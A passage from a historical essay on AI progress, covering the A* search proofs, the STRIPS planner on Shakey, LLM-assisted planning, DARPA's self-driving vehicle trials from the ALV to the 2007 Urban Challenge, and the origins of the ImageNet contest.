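The proof is by contradiction. Let C be the cost of the cheapest route. Until A* stops, there is always an open node on that route whose g equals the lowest cost of reaching it. At first this node is S, and whenever A* expands such a node, one further along the route takes its place. Since h never overestimates, the f of this node is at most C. Suppose A* is about to stop at the goal with a route that costs more than C. The goal's h is 0, so its f is the cost of that route, which is more than C. The open node on the cheapest route has an f of at most C, so A* would have expanded it instead.

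A* can't run forever either. Every arc has a cost of at least δ, so any node more than C/δ steps from the start has an f above C, and A* will always expand the open node on the lowest-cost route before any such node. Only a finite number of nodes lie within C/δ steps, and A* can reopen each of them only a finite number of times.

The overestimate in the example invalidates the first part of this argument. B is on the optimal route and its g of 4 is correct, but its f is 11, above the C of 7.

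A second theorem is about how many nodes A* expands. It requires consistent estimates, meaning that the estimate at one node is never more than the distance to another node plus the estimate there. Estimates of 8 at one town and 1 at another town 6 away would break this rule. If the estimates are consistent, A* expands no more nodes than any other algorithm with the same guarantee and no better information, apart from ties. An algorithm that skipped one of those nodes could miss a shorter route through it, because some map that fits the algorithm's information contains such a route.

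### Running time

This second theorem is about the number of nodes expanded, but running time also depends on how long each estimate takes to compute. Hart and colleagues compared three estimates of road distance. If the goal is 3 km east and 4 km north, the straight-line distance is 5 km. Half the sum of the two distances, 3.5 km, takes less arithmetic and is never too high, but A* usually expands more nodes with it because it is lower than the straight-line distance. The full sum, 7 km, often saves work, but it is sometimes too high, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest path.

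If the estimate is 0 everywhere, A* has no information about the direction of the goal and searches outward from the start on all sides. On a fairly even street map, doubling the distance to the goal then means expanding about four times as many junctions, which computers can handle quite well.

The growth is much worse when each node stands for an arrangement of things. Shakey's world had seven rooms and three boxes, so there were 7⁴ = 2,401 ways to assign the robot and boxes to rooms. With ten boxes there would be 7¹¹, or nearly two billion. If every state has b possible successors and the shortest plan has d steps, a search without an estimate may have to examine roughly b^d states. A better estimate makes the exponent smaller, but in the usual textbook analysis, the search still grows exponentially if the estimate is always too low by a fixed percentage.

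Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, give an idea of how much the estimate matters in practice. They ran one search program on 720 planning tasks from eight kinds of problem, with half an hour for each. The program solved 120 tasks with no estimate and 243 with a standard general-purpose one. It used a relative of A* that ranks nodes by h and ignores g, so its plans worked but were not necessarily the shortest.

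### What the theorem leaves to people

Suppose a fence blocks the road from B to G and the map does not show it. A* returns S–A–B–G at cost 7, as before. The theorem still holds, because it is about the graph, and this is the cheapest route on the graph, but nobody can drive it. The cheapest drivable route is S–A–G at cost 9, which A* returned earlier only because of a bad estimate.

The inventors of A* wrote that "the first responsibility of the investigator" is to make sure that the model represents the problem adequately. They considered how to choose the arcs and costs so that a graph is realistic "beyond the scope of the discussion".

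The user of A* must therefore supply the graph, the costs, the goal and the estimate. On a road map this looks like very little work, since surveyors have already done most of it. An open floor takes much more work, because it has no nodes or arcs until somebody decides what they are. For Shakey's FINDPATH routine, the programmers chose the possible turning points around each obstacle as the nodes. The routine also had to test whether each of these points lay outside the room or inside another obstacle, according to *Research and Applications*, the report by Raphael, Duda and colleagues to NASA on the project's work up to October 1971.

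The user must also choose the costs. FINDPATH's preference for the fewest straight legs is equivalent to giving every leg a cost of 1, whatever its length. Hart and colleagues had remarked in 1968 that methods which count steps are the same as A* with an estimate of 0 and a cost of 1 on every arc. They thought that people who praised such methods for finding the path with the fewest steps had formulated their problem imprecisely if they really wanted the lowest-cost path. Preferring fewer legs was sensible for Shakey, but the programmers had to decide that themselves because no algorithm could have done so.

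A* provably excels at solving a pathfinding problem that someone has already formulated, but it does not formulate the problem. A person finding their way across a strange town does both, deciding along the way which streets, stairs and gaps in the hedge count as routes. People in the 1960s who took pathfinding as a test of intelligence may well have been thinking of both abilities.

### STRIPS and the search for plans

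STRIPS, Shakey's planner, extended search from routes to actions. Each node is a "world model" (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a set of logical statements describing everything relevant about the robot's surroundings. Each arc is an action that turns one world model into another. A plan is then a path from the present state of the world to one in which the goal is true.

This made the search far more widely useful, but people had to write much more by hand. The world model in Shakey's planned door-blocking experiment began with 170 statements, which Raphael and colleagues called "quite large" compared with those of any earlier problem-solving program. The statements gave the position of every wall, which rooms each door joined, and which doors were clear. They listed two of the three boxes as pushable. They also marked one room's contents as unknown, which the robot used to decide where to stop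 and take pictures.

The programmers also described each action. For BLOCK, which pushes a box in front of a door, they wrote:

- The preconditions are that the robot and the box are in the same room, that the box is pushable, that the door is clear on that side, and that the door leads from that room to another.
- The facts to delete are the old positions of the robot and the box, whatever either of them was next to, and the statement that the door is clear.
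- The facts to add are that the box blocks the door and that the robot is next to the box.

The short lists of changes were the main invention. An earlier SRI system by Cordell Green represented everything in logic, including what each action left unchanged. It needed an explicit rule that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and after every move it might have to prove again that a particular box was still in place. This is the frame problem. Most actions leave most facts unchanged, and stating so for every case is tedious. Nilsson and Fikes avoided this by having STRIPS keep every fact that an action's description did not delete.

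The convention works only if the description is complete. If a programmer forgot to delete the statement that the door is clear, STRIPS could plan a trip through a blocked door, for the same reason that A* can plan a route through a fence missing from its map. The programmers also had to record which facts depend on others. For example, "Box 1 is next to box 2" depends on where both boxes are, so it must be deleted when either box moves.

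STRIPS used a theorem-proving program to narrow down which actions to try, because Nilsson and Fikes expected that trying every possible action in every state would produce far too many states. The program tried to prove that the goal was already true. When it failed, STRIPS looked for actions whose added facts would help complete the proof. This rule of thumb saved a great deal of work, but it ignored the facts an action would delete, so an action that supplied one missing step could destroy another part of the same proof. Unlike A*, STRIPS did not guarantee a lowest-cost path.

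In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called STRIPS "extremely limited". It allowed only one action at a time, treated actions as instantaneous, and assumed that nothing changed except through the robot's own actions. They also described their answer to the frame problem as "vague and flawed", and wrote that no one made it precise for many years. Even so, most research on automatic planning used their framework for a long time. They suggest that the field may have needed such drastic simplifications to make any early progress.

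Fikes and Nilsson report that, because of these simplifications, the result of carrying out a plan on Shakey often differed from the one STRIPS had predicted. They therefore wrote a monitor that worked out which facts the remaining steps depended on at each point in the plan. After each action, the monitor found the latest point whose required facts were all true and continued from there. If a step had failed, the robot repeated it. If a later step's purpose had already been achieved by chance, the robot skipped ahead.

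This and the vision routines that added unexpected boxes to the model let the machine correct some of the formulation on its own. But the programmers had provided the category "box" and the statements that could apply to a box, and the model could not represent a wet floor or a person in the doorway as such. The monitor also treated the sensor reports as correct.

### Search in later systems

Search is useful for more than guiding robots through tidy rooms, and it does very well at handling unrelated tasks without redesign. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* page lists driving directions, computer games and the understanding of written text as current uses of A*. Planning programs are similarly versatile. They read problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which still describes actions by preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS did. A single planner can solve problems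 about lifts, delivery trucks and sliding boxes without any change to its code, as long as someone writes the PDDL files.

Machines have also taken over some of the human work of designing the estimate h. In the 2025 experiment, Corrêa and colleagues asked language models to write h as a short computer program. For each kind of problem, a model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers' software kept the one that did best on smaller practice tasks. With estimates by DeepSeek R1, the search solved 373 of the 720 tasks, compared with 243 with the standard estimate. All the model-written estimates together cost about $7. The gains were uneven. The number of tasks solved rose from 24 to 66 out of 90 in one block-stacking problem but fell from 31 to 30 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. A bad estimate could waste time but couldn't produce a wrong plan, because the search program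 checked that every action was allowed.

Search is also used in mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system based on the same ideas as the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaProof searches through possible proof steps in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand, so, as with A*, people formulated the problem and the program searched for a solution.

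Some general-purpose models can now solve formulated problems without a search program. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares models and planners on the same 360 new tasks in PDDL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced the meaningful names, so it was not relying mainly on familiar words. But the planners ran on a single processor core and solved some tasks in seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. A model's plan also comes with no guarantee that it is correct, so separate software had to check each one. Classical planners were still far ahead at finding the shortest plan, rather than any plan that works.

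Models have begun to formulate problems themselves, which is a more important change for the question of generality. The goal is the easiest part to formulate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating video-game testers' informal requests into formal goals, and every model got more than 92% right. *Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, late 2025) reported that models could describe a particular problem from a picture well enough, but that writing the rules for what actions do still typically required human expertise or trial and error in the environment.

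*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) went further, with a language-model agent that writes both files from a description in ordinary English. The description names the possible actions, but the agent has to work out their preconditions and effects. It writes a draft, runs a standard planner on it, reads the errors and revises, for up to 50 rounds. The researchers then ran each plan in a simulator that the agent had never had access to. The plans worked for 89.6% of 106 problems, from four kinds of problem set aside for the test. Models that wrote the plan directly, without a planner, solved at most 74.5%.

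This is good evidence that search can be part of a system that handles many kinds of problems, but weaker evidence that progress in search was bringing such a system closer, because the new ability to formulate problems came from training language models on text. The agent's mistakes also show why formulating a problem requires background knowledge. In one problem, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs, and the models' plans often moved a ring from underneath another. The description didn't say this was impossible, because any human reader would know. Laule and colleagues added a second model that reads the plan and the English description, but not the formal rules, and looks for steps that make no physical sense.

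The researchers still wrote the English description of each kind of problem themselves, along with sample problems for a model to imitate. Every problem also came with a complete list of the objects, where they started and where they had to end up.

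## DARPA's field trials of self-driving vehicles, 1984 to 2007

A vehicle driving outdoors has to find the objects around it with its own sensors, because it has no complete list of them. DARPA tested whether machines could do this in the Autonomous Land Vehicle project of the 1980s, in desert races in 2004 and 2005, and in a race through traffic in 2007.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA started Strategic Computing, a research programme in AI and computer hardware, and picked several military applications to demonstrate the research's value. One was the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), which the aerospace company Martin Marietta built from its own work and that of several research laboratories. It had eight wheels, a shelter full of computers, a colour video camera and a laser scanner that measured distances up to 20 metres.

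*The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) set out a series of increasingly difficult demonstrations. A human operator would choose the goals, beginning with following a road for a kilometre. *UGV History 101* (Gage, 1995) recorded what the vehicle achieved.

| Planned in 1985 | Achieved |
| --- | --- |
| May 1985: 1 km of smooth road at 5 km/h | 1985: 1 km at 3 km/h |
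| November 1985: 5 km of road with sharp corners at 10 km/h | 1986: 4.5 km at 10 km/h |
| 1986: 20 km of road with obstacles at 20 km/h | 1987: 4.5 km with obstacles, at 14.5 km/h on average |
| 1987: 10 km across country at 5 km/h | 1987: 0.6 km at up to 3 km/h |

According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the ALV made the first autonomous cross-country drive based on sensor data in August 1987. Over about a year, it drove routes of several kilometres among scrub oaks, gullies and rock outcrops, and occasionally detected and steered around team members. It reached 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about 75% of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h.

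Hughes, another aerospace company, supplied the software for these runs. *Autonomous cross-country navigation with the ALV* (Daily, Harris and colleagues, 1988) describes two key experiments in which the vehicle avoided both obstacles known beforehand and unknown ones. The vehicle could use its sensors to steer around a bush, but its planner could not use the sensor data to revise the overall route.

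The 75% is less impressive than it sounds because the team chose routes without obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, and it could reliably detect only those at least two to three feet high. The National Research Council warned that speeds from such trials did not show how fast a vehicle could travel on unknown ground. The ALV also identified obstacles by shape alone, so it could mistake a dense bush it could have pushed through for something solid.

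The demonstrations stopped soon afterwards, though it is unclear whether DARPA cancelled the whole project. Gage writes that in early 1988 the focus moved from military demonstrations to scientific experiments in off-road navigation. Martin Marietta's role as the main contractor "suddenly ended", according to FreakTakes' *An Interview with Chuck Thorpe*. The National Research Council says the programme ended in 1989.

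Looking back at Shakey, the National Research Council concluded that a robot's abilities depend mainly on its vision and much less on its planning. Robot vision improved unevenly in the 1990s. ALVINN, a neural network from Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer by watching a person drive, and by 1991 it had driven on roads at over 80 km/h. Cross-country driving remained slow, and in DARPA's next programme, Demo II, a vehicle could do only about 3 mph when it had to avoid obstacles eight inches high.

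### The race that nobody finished

Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA wanted vehicles that could average at least 15 to 20 mph, and most existing research vehicles were far too slow. It therefore offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive 142 miles through the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with nobody on board and no human help.

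DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) gives the official results. Of 106 teams that applied, 15 qualified and two of those withdrew before the start. The best vehicle, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, left the road on a mountain bend at mile 7.4 and got caught on a berm, a low bank of earth. (Other accounts give slightly different distances, all of them a little over 7 miles.)

Some of the other vehicles failed because of perception. TerraMax, a large truck, kept detecting bushes near the road and backing away from them, and it got no further than mile 1.2. But one vehicle stopped on a hill because its software did not give the engine enough throttle, another flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and a third never left the start area because its brakes had locked. The last three failures show how many separate parts have to work at the same time for hours, not how much intelligence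 desert driving needs. DARPA's own AI managers also argued for integration on these grounds.

### Five finishers in 2005

DARPA doubled the prize and tried again on 8 October 2005, over a 131.6-mile course that began and ended at Primm, Nevada. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), its staff picked 118 of the 195 applicant teams to visit, invited 43 to a test track and let 23 start. To keep the course unfamiliar, DARPA closed the surrounding area to the teams at the end of July and revealed the exact route only two hours before the start.

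The course included a dry lake bed, gravel roads, underpasses and more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees. Near the end it went down Beer Bottle Pass, a steep and narrow road with a sheer drop on one side. Five vehicles finished, and *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2005) lists the times DARPA announced two days later.

| Vehicle | Team | Time | Average speed |
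| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanley | Stanford University | 6 h 53 min 58 s | 19.1 mph |
| Sandstorm | Carnegie Mellon (Red Team) | 7 h 4 min 50 s | 18.6 mph |
| H1ghlander | Carnegie Mellon (Red Team Too) | 7 h 14 min 0 s | 18.2 mph |
| KAT-5 | Gray Team | 7 h 30 min 16 s | 17.5 mph |
| TerraMax | Oshkosh Truck | over 10 hours | 10.2 mph |

TerraMax spent the night on the course because DARPA stopped it at sunset to protect the crew following it, then let it finish the next morning. Counts of four finishers exclude TerraMax because it missed the time limit. DARPA told Congress that Stanley's time was 6 hours 53 minutes 8 seconds, but this is probably an error, since the Stanford team's paper gives the announced time.

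The best of the other 18 vehicles got 81 miles, so most of a carefully selected field still failed to finish. But the result was hardly a fluke, because the four fastest vehicles finished within 37 minutes of one another and came from three separate organisations.

Measurements by Stanley's builders suggest that progress was more gradual than the race results made it look. The best vehicle covered 5% of the course in 2004, and 19 months later several could complete one. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, tracked the average distance between failures serious enough for the safety driver to take over. It rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The car drove its last 418 test miles before the qualifying event without such a failure.

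In a simple model where failure is equally likely at every point on the road and the average distance between failures is m miles, the chance of driving 132 miles without a failure is e^(−132/m). That chance is about 1 in 700 when m is 20 miles and about 73% when m is 418 miles. Steady work on reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap to anyone who watches only the races, because it can take a vehicle from almost certain failure to probable success in a few months.

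### Stanley's route and position

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with its sensors on the roof and six computers in the boot, three of which ran the race software. The Stanford team treated the race as a software problem, partly because DARPA had told the competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically handle the whole course.

DARPA gave each team the route as a file of 2,935 points, each with a longitude, a latitude, the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit. The corridor was between 3 and 30 metres wide, roughly following the width of the road, and the speed limits ranged from 5 to 50 mph. People had therefore done almost all the pathfinding beforehand, and Thrun and colleagues write that "no global path planning was required".

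A program turned these points into a smooth curve that stayed close to them, avoided sharp bends and never left the corridor. Smoothing the entire course took about 20 seconds on a laptop. The program then lowered the speed limits wherever the car would otherwise take a bend too fast or brake too hard before one. The team loaded the curve into the car, which received no further information about the course.

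To follow the curve, Stanley estimated its position, speed and tilt 100 times a second, using satellite positioning (GPS), motion sensors and the turning of its wheels. In an underpass, where GPS failed, it relied on the wheels and motion sensors and slowed to 10 mph. In one test on a paved road, the position estimate was off by only 1.7 metres after 1.3 km without GPS.

### Finding ground to drive on

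Even with an exact position, Stanley had to map the ground ahead, because the file did not show rocks and its corridor did not always line up with the road. Stanley did this with five lasers, which pointed forwards and down at slightly different angles. Each sweep of a laser measured 181 distances, and these built up into a three-dimensional cloud of points as the car moved.

The software divided the ground into a grid and compared the heights of nearby points. It marked a square as an obstacle if two of these points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 cm. It marked the square as drivable if it had readings there and found no such difference. It treated squares without readings as unknown.

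At first this rule worked badly because of small errors in the car's estimate of its own tilt. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree makes a point look about 26 cm too high or too low, which is enough to make a flat road look like it has an obstacle on it. In the team's test data, the rule wrongly marked 12.6% of known drivable ground as an obstacle. Better motion sensors would have fixed this, but they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

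The team noticed that the false heights depended on the time between readings. Two readings taken almost together have nearly the same tilt error, so the difference between them is reliable, but the error can drift between readings taken further apart. The team modelled the variance of the error in a height difference as proportional to the time between the readings, so 100 times as long between readings makes the typical error 10 times as large. The software then used this model to calculate the probability of a real obstacle. A 25 cm step between nearly simultaneous readings is probably a rock, but the same step between readings a second apart may be only tilt error.

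This model had several unknown parameters, such as how quickly the error drifts, and Stanley's software learned them from human driving. A person drove the car only over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on each side, at a distance set by hand, as obstacles. It then changed one parameter at a time by a fixed amount and kept the change if its map matched the labels better. When no change helped, it halved the amount and tried again.

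On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. A program could achieve that by calling everything drivable, so the team also checked the strips at the sides, where the share marked as obstacles fell only from 22.6% to 22.0%. That share was never near 100% because most of the ground there was flat. Thrun and colleagues credit the improvement to the new error model and the learning together, so it does not measure what learning achieved by itself. People had the idea that time mattered, and the learning found good values for a few numbers.

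### A camera to look further ahead

The lasers could detect obstacles reliably only up to about 22 metres away, which was far enough to drive safely at 25 mph. The team thought it would need 35 mph to finish in time, so it added a colour camera that could often pick out the road 70 metres ahead.

The colour of a desert road in a camera image varies with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so a fixed description would soon have been wrong. Stanley's software instead used laser readings to learn what the road looked like. It took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had shown to be drivable, found the same patch in the camera image, and treated its pixels as examples of road. It grouped their colours into a few clusters and looked for similar colours further away, counting only areas connected to the known patch as road.

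As the car drove, it gradually adjusted the clusters to each new image, and it could add a new cluster when the surface changed abruptly. At the qualifying event, it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. The car continued this learning during the race, whereas the team had finished tuning the laser map beforehand.

The camera was less reliable than the lasers. In tests on mountain roads, it recognised about 88% of drivable ground 10 to 20 metres away but only 55% beyond 50 metres. It also could not identify grass beside a paved road as drivable until the car got closer. The team therefore never used the camera to steer. If it could not detect a clear road for 40 metres ahead, the car slowed to 25 mph to give the lasers time to detect any obstacles.

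Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes. Sandstorm took 7 hours 4 minutes 50 seconds, so learning from camera images may well have decided who won the $2 million, although Stanley would have finished easily without it.

The camera system was far from what Papert had wanted in 1966. It sorted pixels by colour into drivable and not drivable, and it did not identify objects. The team noted that its task differed from general image interpretation because the system had laser readings to learn from. The team also admitted that the software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

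### Steering and speed

Stanley planned its path over the next 15 to 25 metres ten times a second. It considered a set of paths that moved it left or right of the smooth curve by different amounts, some gradually and others as quickly as it could without skidding. It ruled out paths the car could not physically follow and scored the rest, with penalties for hitting obstacles, leaving the corridor and straying from the middle of the road. The programmers had reduced the problem to a small search over two choices, how far to move sideways and how quickly.

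The preference for the middle of the road came from knowledge of deserts, where rocks, brush and fence posts are mostly at the sides. A car that keeps to the middle avoids most of them "without ever detecting them". The team counted this preference among the most useful parts of the system, though it would work poorly in a car park.

A steering program then kept the car on the chosen path. Its basic rule for the angle of the front wheels was

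wheel angle = ψ + arctan(k × x / u)

where ψ is the direction of the path relative to the car, x is the distance of the front wheels from the path, u is the speed, and k sets how strongly the car corrects. With k equal to 1 and the car pointing along the path but one metre to the side of it, the wheels turn about 11 degrees towards the path at 5 metres a second and about 6 degrees at 10 metres a second. The smaller angle at the higher speed brings the car back at almost the same rate. For small errors the distance shrinks as e^(−kt), so with k equal to 1 a gap of 20 cm falls to about 7 cm after one second and 1 cm after three. The team added corrections for the steering motor's delay and for tyres slipping.

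Stanley drove at the lowest of three recommended speeds: one from the path, one from a program that checked for faults such as loss of GPS, and one based on the slope and roughness of the ground. When it hit a rut, it slowed down and then sped up gradually, because ruts tend to come in groups. To set the largest acceptable jolt and how quickly the car regained speed, the team recorded a person driving over rough ground and chose the values that best matched the recording.

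In the race, the speeds calculated in advance applied over 68.2% of the distance. Over the other 31.8%, Stanley slowed down further in response to its sensors, mostly for rough or steep ground. Its laser data also stalled 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds, which put false obstacles on the map. The car swerved noticeably four times to avoid them, and once it drove briefly up on a berm. The berm happened to be drivable, so luck had some part in the result.

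### What the desert race could show

The race is good evidence that a machine could sense an unfamiliar road and stay on it for hours. At Beer Bottle Pass, the corridor in DARPA's file lined up badly with the real road, and a berm on the left extended well into the corridor. Stanley drove on average 66 cm to the right of the corridor's centre, and Thrun and colleagues think that driving 66 cm further left would have been fatal in many places. A car that only followed the GPS points would probably not have finished.

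However, the road was only partly unfamiliar. The team had tested on the 2004 course and in the Arizona desert, and much of its software relied on features that such roads share. The result is therefore weaker evidence about other kinds of road, and the race provided no evidence about tasks other than driving.

Stanley's planning was also much simpler than Shakey's. Thrun and colleagues compare their software to a well-known three-layer design for robots, "albeit without a long-term symbolic planning method". Shakey's designers had expected it to respond to a blocked door by working out a route through another room. If a rockfall had filled the corridor in the desert, Stanley could not have found another road or judged whether the trip was still worth making. People had chosen the goal and the route, and the car decided what to do over the next few seconds. It drove far better than Shakey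 because its sensing and control were better.

The race had no moving traffic either. Stanley met only one other robot, H1ghlander, and DARPA paused that vehicle at mile 101.5 so Stanley could pass it as a stationary obstacle. The team wrote that Stanley was "unable to navigate in traffic".

### Above Deep Blue, or a way to attract engineers

Some experts at the time ranked the 2005 result above Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory. There is a good case for this ranking if the criterion is how hard it is for a machine to deal with the physical world. A chess program has exact information about the position of every piece and the effect of every move, whereas Stanley had to act on measurements that were often wrong, drive over ground that shook its sensors, and do so without being able to undo its actions. If Moravec is right that perception is the deep part of intelligence, the desert race was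 by far the more important milestone.

The race, like the chess match, is limited as evidence of general intelligence because neither machine could do a second task. But Stanley's methods, such as learning from examples and reasoning with probabilities, had uses beyond driving.

DARPA's stated aim was more modest. It wanted to spark interest in science and engineering. After the 2004 race, its director, Tony Tether, told reporters that "it didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course" (Route Fifty, *Online Extra*, 2004). Tether had reason to play down the result, since nobody had finished, but DARPA's written goals also emphasized bringing in people who had never worked on military problems. For 2005 it added the goal of demonstrating a vehicle that could cross rugged ground at useful speeds and distances.

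By that standard the second race succeeded. DARPA told Congress that the race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could do this, but that a vehicle that could operate safely in every environment "remains a challenge". The first claim is fair if it means only that success was possible, since 18 of the 23 starters failed. DARPA also predicted that the success of learning in the race would affect other areas of "machine learning and cognition". The race could provide little evidence for this because its vehicles attempted only driving.

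### The Urban Challenge

DARPA's next race, on 3 November 2007, added traffic. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt et al., 2008) describes the task as a 97 km (60-mile) drive through an urban environment, among other moving vehicles and under the rules of the California Driver Handbook. Vehicles had to merge, pass, park and take their turn at junctions. Of the 89 teams that registered, 53 got to demonstrate their vehicles to DARPA, 36 went on to the qualifying event and 11 reached the final.

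Six vehicles finished, according to DARPA. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon and its industrial partners, won in just over four hours. Stanford's new car, Junior, finished 19 minutes behind.

Boss could do several things that Stanley could not. It had three layers of planning:

- The mission planner compared all the possible routes to the next checkpoint on a map of the road network. It took account of speed limits, blocked roads and the time that each manoeuvre would take, so it might reject a fast road that required a U-turn.
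- The behavioural layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction, and it handled recovery when something went wrong.
- The motion planner chose the path over the next stretch of road. In a car park, where there are no lanes to follow, it searched over the car's position, the way it was facing and whether it was moving forwards or backwards.

The vehicle also kept a list of other moving vehicles, a map of fixed obstacles, and its own position relative to the road. Pathfinding was therefore part of the task again, but this time a machine did it while driving and could change its route when it found a road blocked. This is much closer to the combination of planning and sensing that SRI had hoped for with Shakey, in a far less tidy environment.

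The Urban Challenge is better evidence of ability in varied situations than the desert race, because a vehicle could not finish by doing one thing well for hours. But the situations came from a list the teams had known about for more than a year. Urmson and colleagues divided the behavioural layer into programs for driving in a lane, handling intersections and selecting goals, and wrote its rules for these kinds of situations. Cars arriving at a junction in an unexpected order would test those rules, but a police officer waving traffic through a red light would require something the designers had not included.

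DARPA also left out much of what makes city driving difficult. The race took place on the closed streets of a former air base, where the traffic consisted of other robots and trained human drivers. There were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. DARPA supplied a map of the roads, including where vehicles had to stop, and the checkpoints each vehicle had to visit. Boss was built for speeds of up to 48 km/h (30 mph). Urmson and colleagues acknowledge that it "made a few mistakes". The six finishers drove only a few hundred miles in total, far too few to estimate how often such vehicles would crash.

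Participants emphasized somewhat different things about what came next. Carnegie Mellon's team leader, William "Red" Whittaker, said in Electronic Design's *Boss collects $2 million paycheck DARPA Urban Challenge* that once people's perception of what is possible changes, "it never goes back". Campbell, How and Murray, in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, a survey based mainly on their experience of the race, pointed to long-term research problems that were still unsolved. Both views were partly right. Members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams went on to the Google project that became the driverless-taxi company Waymo, but the work took many more years.

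Boss won with very little object identification. Its builders relied mainly on lasers and radar because they thought measuring another vehicle's distance and speed directly was more important than getting "richer, but more difficult to interpret" data from cameras. Knowing that something the size of a car was approaching at 20 mph was usually enough on a closed course, but a driver on a public street also needs to know whether an object at the kerb is a child or a postbox, because a child might run into the road.

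## Image recognition contests and the human error rate

Object identification is the task of telling, for example, a child from a postbox. DARPA funded research on it for decades, but university researchers created and ran ImageNet, the contest that settled which method worked best. Google, Facebook and two universities sponsored the contest.

### DARPA's Image Understanding programme

DARPA began a programme called Image Understanding with a workshop in March 1975, nine years after Papert's Summer Vision Project. *Image Understanding Workshop* (Baumann, 1978) quotes J. C. R. Licklider, the head of the sponsoring office, on the programme's goals. It was to develop "generalized technology" instead of solutions to specific problems, but it also had to show within five years that it had solved an important military problem. Possible uses included interpreting reconnaissance photographs, making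 maps and guiding remotely piloted vehicles.

By 1978 thirteen universities and companies were taking part. Their papers covered matching edges between two views of a scene, describing shapes with rules like those of grammar, and following roads in aerial photographs. In this kind of scene analysis, people worked out what to look for and wrote it into the program. Westinghouse wanted to build a "smart sensor" that would mark possible targets on a screen and leave the decision to a human operator. An Army study had found that an operator could cope with 0.5 to 1.8 false alarms per frame, depending on how fast the system ran.

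The programme lasted more than 20 years and gradually moved from basic research to applied systems, according to Strat, Chellappa and Patel (2020) in *Vision and Robotics*. DARPA also funded a study of neural networks in 1987 and then an eight-year programme in which the networks did well at recognising speech, sonar signals and military targets, according to Alspector and Dietterich (2020) in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*. Researchers later moved to other statistical methods with clearer mathematical foundations. DARPA returned to neural networks with a Deep Learning programme in 2009, but Alspector and Dietterich say the investment paid off only after the ImageNet result of 2012.

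### How the contest worked

ImageNet began at Princeton as a project to collect pictures. Fei-Fei Li, who led it, thought that a vision system, like a child, needs to see many examples of something, perhaps a thousand pictures of German shepherds, before it can recognise it at a glance. Many colleagues doubted that a dataset was worth a scientist's time. "Prestige comes from building models," Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a student, told Princeton Engineering.

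*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ImageNet team collected its pictures. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. For each category, the team sent the synonyms to several image search engines. To get more results, it added a broader word to the query, so that "whippet" became "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

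Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at each candidate picture for ImageNet beside a definition and answered whether it contained the object defined. Several people voted on each picture, and the team required more votes for difficult categories such as "Burmese cat" than for "cat". By August 2014 ImageNet had about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

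The workers were confirming a suggested label, which is easier than coming up with one. A photograph of a desk may show a computer mouse, a keyboard and a telephone, but it has only one label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that this label typically depended on which search term had turned up the picture, and often did not match the most prominent object.

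The annual contest started in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories. From 2012 on, entrants received about 1.28 million labelled pictures for training and 50,000 more for checking their work. The organisers scored entrants on another 100,000 pictures whose labels were kept secret. No category could contain another, so the list could not include both "dog" and "beagle". In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

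Because a picture could show several things but had only one label, each program could make five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which none of the five matches the label. The top-1 error counts only the first guess. Here is an invented test with four pictures:

| Label | Program's five guesses, in order | First guess right? | Any of the five right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
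| banana | banana, broom, bagel, acorn, candle | yes | yes |
| strawberry | apple, strawberry, bagel, acorn, broccoli | no | yes |
| beagle | basset, bloodhound, beagle, boxer, bluetick | no | yes |
| bucket | barrel, beaker, broom, candle, carton | no | no |

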